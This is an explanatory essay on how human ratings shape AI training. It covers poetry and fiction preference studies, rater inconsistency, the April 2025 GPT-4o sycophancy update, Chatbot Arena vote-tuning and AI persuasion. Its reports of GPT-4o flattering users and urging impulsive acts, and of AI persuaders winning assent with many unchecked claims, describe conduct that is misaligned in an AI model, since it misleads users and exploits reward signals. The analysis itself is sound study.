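For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. In their first experiment, people distinguished these from the poets' own work correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, 696 people rated five AI poems and five human ones on 14 qualities. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and each scored higher than all five human poems. Originality was the only quality on which the two groups did not clearly differ.

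The researchers told some participants that humans had written all ten poems and others that an AI had. The poems scored 0.8 points lower when they were attributed to AI. Meincke and colleagues found a similar prejudice in a second experiment with 642 people. Before seeing any advice, participants said they would rather hear from a human expert 73 per cent of the time. Among participants who read both pieces of advice, those told the sources chose the human's 53 per cent of the time, and those not told chose it 46 per cent of the time. Knowing the source counts against AI, so prejudice can't explain why the AI poems came out ahead.

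Having seven hundred raters doesn't compensate for having only five poems of each kind. The experiment used one poem per poet, so it compared imitations of five poets with real work by the other five. Some of the difference could come from which poets were in each group.

Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems largely because they were easier to understand. The AI imitation of Plath is plainly about sadness, whereas T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" compares the readers of a defunct newspaper to a field of corn and mentions a seventeenth-century French moralist. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses, they wrote something like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. Nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year at most.

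Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation but rejects the claim in the original paper's title that AI poems are indistinguishable from human ones. Almost all of ChatGPT's poems rhyme in simple patterns, usually in four-line verses, and a rule based on this correctly sorts about 88 per cent of the collection into AI and human poems. He finds no original thought or phrase in the AI poems, and lists lines he considers particularly terrible, such as "That helps us to cope and to cope", from an imitation of Allen Ginsberg. One of the "Chaucer" poems is just the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing.

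Davis says the real Whitman poem he discusses is incomparably better than the imitation, and that this is close to an objective truth. He also says someone might quite reasonably prefer the imitation, which is cheerful and shallow. The two claims are compatible, because a person can prefer a detective story on a train without thinking it a better book than *Middlemarch*. Porter and Machery asked about quality and not just preference, but a reader who finds a poem incomprehensible can base her judgment of its quality on little except whether she enjoyed it.

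Other studies give mixed evidence on how much ease of reading matters. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people who compared a human text with an AI text considered the human one more readable only about 30 per cent of the time, and they tended to assume that the more readable text was human. But *Parallelisms and deviations*, a study of poems, proverbs and humorous couplets, found that readers gave poems the highest aesthetic ratings and the lowest comprehensibility ratings. People evidently enjoy some difficult writing. They may need a reason to expect the effort to be worthwhile, and someone paid two dollars to rate ten unfamiliar poems has little reason to make that effort.

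### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing with 516 readers who had college degrees but no training as writers. The writers and three AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content.

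Readers then saw one AI excerpt and one human excerpt, both unlabeled, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original author's text and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works, and repeated the test with excerpts from these versions.

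Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than percentages would. They divide the odds that readers choose an AI excerpt by the odds that they choose a human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt 58 per cent of the time, the ratio is (58/42)², or about 1.9. The table converts the published ratios to percentages.

| Readers | Question | AI excerpt chosen, instructions only | AI excerpt chosen, after fine-tuning |
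|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

None of the trained writers judged their own work, but they had also written the human excerpts, which gave them some motive to favour human writing. Loyalty might partly explain their first verdict if they could recognise the AI's prose, but it can't explain why they then preferred the fine-tuned AI's excerpts.

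Software that detects AI text flagged 97 per cent of the first set of AI excerpts and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. In the first set, trained writers were less likely to choose an excerpt the more strongly the software flagged it, while general readers' choices hardly changed. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the effect among trained writers. The rest could reflect other faults of style or a dislike of anything that sounded like AI. Readers were not told the sources, but they could have guessed them correctly.

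Fine-tuning teaches a model by example. Trained writers were satisfied with the output only after the model was trained on each author's complete works, even though the earlier instructions had included 20 samples and a description of the author's style, and nobody had since defined the style better. People still had to choose the examples, and they relied on literary prizes and reputations, so the result depended on judgements that critics and juries had already made.

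The test used short excerpts, and a novel requires much more than prose that sounds right for a page. All these studies of writing and advice also used AI models well behind today's, so they are a poor guide to how well AI can write now. Their findings about what readers notice are less likely to be out of date.

### Winning assent with more claims

Volume can also win people over. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to an AI moved about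 14 points towards the policy, and those who talked to the debaters moved 8 points.

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and people rated the strength of its arguments nearly 12 points lower out of 100.

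Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in how far listeners' views moved, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was nearly unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

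People may have had good reason to be persuaded. Someone who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear the one that matters to her, and changing her mind would then be sensible. People may instead have assumed that a long list of arguments must be a strong case, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones can't be responding to accuracy.

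AI persuasion also influenced donations. In a separate experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and an AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7 points to nearly nothing. Zagzebski trusts admiration that survives reflection. Most of this agreement didn't last a year, though people may have forgotten the arguments without reconsidering them. A developer who collects ratings within minutes of an answer measures agreement before it has had time to fade.

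### Whose admiration counts

Chakrabarty's trained writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On the quality of the first set of excerpts, the writers' agreement was 0.41 and the general readers' was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't guarantee that the writers' judgments were accurate, because similar programmes may have taught them to like the same things.

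There is a good case that the trained writers were better judges of style than the general readers, and detection software offers something close to an independent check. It never mistook a human excerpt for AI, so the first AI excerpts had marks that the human ones didn't. Those marks came from the AI, so a faithful imitation of Han Kang shouldn't have them. The trained writers penalised excerpts that had them, and the general readers didn't.

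It is harder to settle which excerpt is better *written*. An editor who has read a thousand short stories may be tired of a phrase that another reader finds fresh, and both are right about how it affects them. The editor has an advantage if she can point out something the other reader then sees too, such as a metaphor that makes no sense. If she can only say that the phrase is overused, the other reader may reasonably not care.

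Training doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. They praised some sentimental verse and were unimpressed by a sonnet by John Donne. George Orwell, whose account Davis quotes, thought most of them would have been reverent if they had seen Donne's name. On that reading, much of the apparent admiration for Donne was respect for his reputation. A sceptic could reply that the students' honest reactions were better evidence and that Donne is overrated, and the experiment alone can't rule that out.

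A developer has to decide what the text is for before deciding whose preference to follow. If she wants a poem for a birthday card, the person receiving it is a better judge than a professor of literature. If she wants an imitation of a particular novelist, she should ask people who know the novels well. For advice about a quarrel, the user's rating is a poor guide to whether the advice was fair, since users rated the flattering model highest even though it made them less willing to apologise. The other person in the quarrel never rates the advice, but a developer could at least recruit raters to read it from that person's side and see whether they admire it too.

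## What rating datasets show about the raters

After deciding whose preferences to follow, a developer still has to find out whether those people have preferences about the answers she shows them. Researchers can check this in a few published datasets where the same person happened to score the same answer more than once. They can also search large sets of choices for what the raters responded to, perhaps without knowing it.

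### Scoring the same answer twice

In 1964 Philip Converse compared the answers that people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier and later answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many people had no opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that some AI raters do the same. They sort ratings into four categories:

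- A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may come out differently next time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the rating process, as when a rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, which should stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

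Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In 44 cases, a rater had given the same reply to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers classed 25 of these cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts, and 1 as a genuine preference that the rater had not fully settled.

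One rater saw the greeting "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers could think of no preference that would explain these scores, so they called this a non-attitude. Another rater scored the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. They called this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. A third rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that just repeated the user's question. They called this an artifact, because the rater had probably not read the reply before giving it 47.

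The 57 per cent is a share of the conflicts, not of all ratings, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only cases in which the scores disagreed. For each case, they judged whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 conflicts over this content as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows partly from how they applied them.

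Some of the conflict over the greeting may come from the scale. A rater could give the reply 100 because it has no faults, or 50 because there is little in it to like, and still prefer it to a rude reply. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way. Jones and Wheadon found comparisons more reliable than scores out of 100, so the conflicts in PRISM are weaker evidence against the comparisons developers usually collect than against scores.

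Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56 per cent of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. This figure overstates the raters' inconsistency, because the researchers matched only the prompts. The replies could differ, and a rater should score a good reply and a bad one differently. In a narrower set of 136 conflicting pairs, only 65 had identical prompts and replies.

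### The same request in different words

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of them made the same request in different words. In 281 cases, one person rated both prompts in one of these pairs. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent.

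The gaps depended heavily on the topic. For two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, 5 per cent of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. For two requests for help in running a nuclear reactor dangerously, 24 per cent did. One rater gave 100 to the version about ignoring alarms and 0 to the version about suppressing automatic shutdown.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. The second reactor prompt asks how to maximise power output, which sounds more like something an engineer would want, and raters scored it 15 points lower on average. Some may have thought they were judging a different request, but a score of 0 is hard to justify under any reading.

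In each of the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse. About 8 per cent of the time, raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version with injuries.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable ratings tend to err in one direction. Averaging them would not remove this bias. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random selections of the same rater's scores. Raters with low ratios scored prompts on the same theme similarly. The half of the raters with higher ratios, whom the researchers call inconsistent, gave harm scores that were on average 13 points lower than those of the other half.

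The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their detailed results, 17 verdicts were reversed when only the consistent half judged and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, and it isn't clear whether the percentage includes only the first set of reversals or both. Some verdicts would also change if a developer kept a random half of the raters, because a panel of five can easily split three to two.

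A developer who removes raters because their scores vary within a theme may get a stricter standard of harm, but not necessarily a more accurate one. Suppose one rater gives a harm score of 20 to a question about how to avoid self-injury and 95 to a request for encouragement to do it. Her scores vary widely within the theme, as they should. Another rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-injury will look both more consistent and stricter. Such raters could produce a gap in average scores even if they were all perfectly reliable.

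Age, education, politics and the other traits that the researchers examined did little to predict which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5 to 8 per cent of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

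The researchers acknowledge that they still don't know whether removing unstable ratings leads to a better reward model, because they did not train one. Their doubts don't extend to clear cases, such as the choice between the practical plan for the grieving mother and the vague reply.

### Confident answers and missed errors

A rater who scores consistently may still reward the wrong thing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. One group of raters scored overall quality. Another looked for particular kinds of error and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample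 of 300 answers themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters ranked the three styles by errors in exactly the reverse of the researchers' order. They reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found in authoritative answers, and more than one for every two in cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

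The sample contained only about 60 answers in each style, and the researchers concede that their own check was not strictly unbiased, so the true order of the three styles is uncertain. It is much clearer that raters missed most of the errors in authoritative answers, which is the danger Aristotle's remarks about copied manners suggested.

The figures exclude refusals. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent, so a developer who told her model to sound less sure would also get more unhelpful replies.

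Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score that other raters gave. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it much less. This may be partly because raters can't penalise errors they haven't noticed, whereas a refusal is obvious. The examiners who penalised blanks similarly preferred an attempt.

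One fault in an answer also affects how raters judge its other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though switching the prompt had not changed the facts. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and then find errors that fit it.

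People who first looked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Asking raters to list faults may therefore change the preference the list was supposed to explain, as analysing reasons did in the jam experiment, though here the change might be an improvement.

Answers that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). That alone doesn't prove the raters were biased, because people who know a subject tend to write with confidence. Hosking and colleagues offer some early evidence that RLHF strengthens this connection. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got equal scores for quality. But the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

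### From choices to written criteria

Hosking and colleagues decided in advance to study assertiveness, but a developer may also want to discover habits that nobody thought to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them, whereas Constitutional AI starts from written principles.

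Suppose a developer has 65 comparisons, including the one between the two answers to the grieving mother. The developer shows a language model each pair and the rater's choice, then asks for rules that would explain the choice. For the mother's question, the model might propose "select the more concrete response" and "select the response with more practical steps". For another pair, it might propose "select the more specific response" or "select the shorter response".

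This produces a long list of rules with many near-duplicates, so a program groups rules with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. For example, "more concrete" might also stand for "more specific". The language model then applies every remaining rule to every comparison and records which answer the rule favours or that the rule isn't relevant.

The developer then calculates each rule's net score by subtracting the number of comparisons in which it disagrees with the rater from the number in which it agrees. If "more concrete" is relevant to 40 comparisons and agrees with the rater in 28, its net score is 28 − 12 = 16. If "shorter" is relevant to 60 comparisons and agrees in 29, its net score is −2, and she drops it. She also drops rules that are relevant to fewer than a tenth of the comparisons. The rules with the highest net scores become the constitution. To test it, she gives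 only these rules to an AI judge and measures how often the judge makes the same choices as raters on comparisons she had set aside.

Findeis and colleagues first tested their method for extracting rules from preferences on invented data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. It often recovered rules close to the originals. They then reversed a set of real human choices, so that the rejected answer counted as the winner. An AI judge with no rules matched only 27 per cent of the reversed choices. With rules extracted from 65 of them, it matched 66 per cent of another 65. Since the judge usually disagreed with the reversed choices when it had no rules, the rules must have contained real information about them.

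The rules did not clearly improve the AI judge's agreement with the raters when the human choices were left unchanged, since the judge's preferences already matched most of theirs. Good agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the rules explain the raters' choices.

### Length, lists and jokes

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate rules, picked out some that described doubtful habits, and tested these on larger datasets. The table shows results for PRISM and for votes on Chatbot Arena. A rule unrelated to people's choices would match them about half the time.

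| Rule: choose the answer that... | Chatbot Arena: agreement with raters | Chatbot Arena: comparisons where relevant | PRISM: agreement with raters | PRISM: comparisons where relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 57% | 97% | 58% | 97% |
| uses a numbered list | 62% | 46% | 72% | 18% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 57% | 11% | 49% | 31% |
| stresses neutrality over information | 41% | 10% | 58% | 46% |
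| is overly general and vague | 27% | 10% | 26% | 23% |

Raters' preference for lists looks stronger than their preference for length, but length affects more choices. In 100 PRISM comparisons, a rule that favours longer responses is right about 15 more times than it is wrong, and a rule that favours lists is right about 8 more times than it is wrong. A reward model could therefore gain more accuracy by learning to favour length than by learning to favour lists.

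The rule describes the longer answer as "overly" long, but raters probably didn't choose it for its excess length, since a longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive. Findeis and colleagues stress that their rules match people's choices without revealing how people made them, and that quite different lists of rules may match equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives reason to expect this. A developer could test whether raters reward length itself by adding empty sentences to good answers and seeing whether the ratings rise.

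Length and lists can still lead raters to prefer answers that contain mistakes. In a study that Hosking and colleagues cite, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human answers on programming questions 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Findeis and colleagues cite Wu and Aji (2023), who found that raters sometimes favoured correct grammar over correct facts.

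The table also shows that raters' preferences differ between settings. PRISM raters leaned towards neutral answers, while Chatbot Arena users leaned against them. PRISM's conversations are largely about controversial subjects, on which many people may want a chatbot not to take sides. Within PRISM, Findeis and colleagues compared two groups of people born in different parts of the world. The rules derived from one group's comparisons favoured concise answers, while those from the other group's often favoured more detail. But they had only 30 comparisons from the first group and 80 from the second, and they tested the rules on the same comparisons they had derived them from, so the result only suggests a difference between the two samples and is weak evidence about the regions.

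Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a different method to recover criteria. They use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into many features, only a few of which are active for any one text. They then look for interpretable features that predict which answer raters chose. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes the same kind of method. It gives "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers" as an example of a concept, and reports that five to ten such concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets.

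The method also distinguishes what a dataset can measure from what its raters preferred. For example, if both answers in every pair have headings, the raters' choices can't show whether they like headings. Without this distinction, a developer might conclude that the raters don't care about headings.

Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users prefer informal answers and jokes, while raters in PRISM and in Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data prefer answers without them. Both preferences may be reasonable, since a joke that suits a discussion site may be out of place in a reply about a medical problem. But a model trained on both kinds of data might suit neither setting.

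The researchers also found that users of LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Changing the labels on the harmful examples improved safety by 37 per cent without reducing general performance. This is better evidence than most audits provide that a habit in the ratings affects what a model learns. But to change the labels, the researchers had to decide for themselves that the users were wrong about those answers.

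### Agreement between raters

Developers often judge their data by how often raters agree, but that rate depends on the task. Even the researchers in Stiennon's project often disagreed about summaries. Findeis and colleagues' results imply that, on one widely used set of general questions, an AI judge with no rules matched the majority of four human raters in about 66 to 73 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random choice.

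Raters agree less about errors that take effort to find. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), raters who had passed a qualifying test looked for factual errors in summaries. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.56 for claims that the source didn't contain, but only 0.19 for claims that distorted the source. To catch a distortion, a rater has to compare the summary closely with the original.

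Hosking and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Some of the difference arises because the study of summaries used Krippendorff's alpha and Hosking's team used Gwet's AC1. The two statistics can differ widely when errors are rare or raters seldom report them.

Alpha and AC1, two measures of agreement between raters, can give very different results for the same ratings. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, and two raters each flag 4 of the 20 but never the same ones. They agree on 92 answers, all of which neither rater flagged. Two people who each flagged 4 answers at random would also agree on about 92, so alpha is −0.04, slightly worse than chance. AC1 is 0.91 because it assumes much less agreement by chance when one verdict is rare. Neither figure shows that both raters missed 12 of the 20 errors.

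Raters who share a weakness, such as trusting a confident tone, will agree on their mistakes. Low agreement isn't always a bad sign, since a lone dissenter may have noticed that an answer about a child's fever gave the adult dose.

Ordinary attention checks won't reveal that raters miss factual errors. Hosking's raters scored answers to the wrong prompt below the genuine ones over 97 per cent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. Yet raters recruited in much the same way missed most of the factual errors in the later experiment. A developer could learn more by planting a few false dates and figures in otherwise good answers, some of them confidently worded, and counting how many the raters catch.

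## Deployed systems: user approval, public rankings and outputs few can judge

Hired raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions. A company that has released a chatbot can also collect reactions from people who asked their own questions and wanted the answers, in numbers that would be too expensive to collect in any study.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

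OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

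An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. At 50 per cent, the frank answer trails by half a point, and training favours flattery. The thumbs signal is equally accurate in both cases. OpenAI had a good reason to include it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

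It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Its account mentions no test that removed only that signal.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call.

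A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version, when the company needed to know whether it was good for users.

The testers seem to have recognised a fault they couldn't name, as Geach would expect of experienced judges. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and if that happened often, their unease was only weak evidence of a fault. The testers were also familiar with OpenAI's guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, so their unease may have come partly from written criteria.

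OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback was part of the evidence that alerted the company, so users helped expose a fault they had probably helped cause. This is probably because a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, while someone who has seen a dozen answers, including other people's, can notice that the model praises everything. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is consistent with this explanation. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

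OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to give its testers' judgement more weight, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteer. The trial may catch some faults, but the volunteers probably like chatbots more than most people do and may not object to a flattering one.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

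When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people on free accounts couldn't choose it.

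These users may have missed some flattery, though they weren't asking for the April update, which had lasted only a few days. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to less than 6 per cent of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5 per cent for the earlier model.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is reasonable evidence of its quality where they could see what they were getting. A novelist who had drafted a book with GPT-4o could compare its dialogue with GPT-5's, and if she thought GPT-4o's was livelier, she was probably right about her own book. Someone who found the model comforting was also right that it had comforted him.

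Users' attachment to a model is much weaker evidence about the quality of its advice. Suppose a man asked GPT-4o whether to leave his job and open a restaurant, and it encouraged him. He would feel just as warmly towards the model if it encouraged everybody as he would if it had weighed his plan and found it sound, so his attachment doesn't help us decide which kind of model he was using. In the experiment on personal conflicts, people trusted the flattering model more.

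Attachment also doesn't prove that the model was at fault, since people become attached to honest friends too. The protests give OpenAI a good reason to keep GPT-4o's warmth, but not its tendency to agree with users. We can't tell from the protests which of these users missed, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in tone, accuracy and much else. A developer could test this by randomly giving some of these users a version that is as warm as GPT-4o but disagrees when it should.

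### Turning votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, publicly ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. Visitors choose between models or declare a tie, and they learn the models' names only after voting, which limits the influence of a famous name.

The operators fit the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and convert the scores to a scale used for chess ratings. On this scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64 per cent of their contests, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53 per cent. Models near the top are often only a few points apart, so a model can rank several places above another but win barely more than half of their contests.

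In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), three of the operators, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, asked how much of a model's score came from length and formatting. They added terms to the scoring formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The same two models meet many times, and each sometimes writes the longer answer. If each wins more often when its answer is longer, the formula attributes that advantage to length and leaves it out of the models' scores. For example, if two equally good models differ only in that one writes more, and that model wins 56 per cent of the time, its lead falls from 42 points to about zero after the correction.

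Length mattered far more than formatting, and correcting for both changed the ranking. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. The operators later made the corrected ranking the default.

As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would predict, the votes can't show how much of the advantage longer answers had was deserved, so the correction may remove credit for some real quality as well as for padding. The corrected ranking is probably still the better guide for someone who wants short, plain answers.

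A developer can also train a model to win votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The two versions may have differed in more than chattiness, so voters' taste for chatty answers and emojis may not explain the whole drop.

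*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the site's practices favoured large companies. It reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models before the Llama 4 release, and that companies could withhold all but their best results. Choosing the best of many results lets a company rank higher through luck. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and the two scores differed by 17 points.

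They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely available weights together received less than a third. When they trained a model on such data, its win rate on a test made of similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors. They said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so no company can report just its luckiest test. They also objected that the paper's simulation treats all versions as equally good, which is like assuming that a basketball league's best shooter is merely lucky.

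That answers part of the criticism, because new votes on the released model would gradually remove the luck. But they wouldn't remove the effect of choosing the version voters liked most, and a company that can try 27 versions will usually find a more likeable one than a company that can try two. This is the same best-of-*n* problem as in Gao's experiments, except that the site's visitors replace the reward model.

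In January 2026 investors valued the company that now runs the ranking at about $1.7 billion. The company sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks, which gives outsiders another reason to ask for its data. The ranking remains useful evidence of which model people will enjoy using for everyday requests, but weaker evidence of how well models handle mathematics or law, where most visitors can't check the answers.

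### Mathematics that few people can judge

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that even professional mathematicians struggled to assess. An unreleased model had produced them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fell into 372 groups of related results, and that most results took about three hours of computing by ChatGPT's most powerful version. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of these 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent.

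About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and some did. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. These seventeen manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but they reflect only the errors that people found almost at once.

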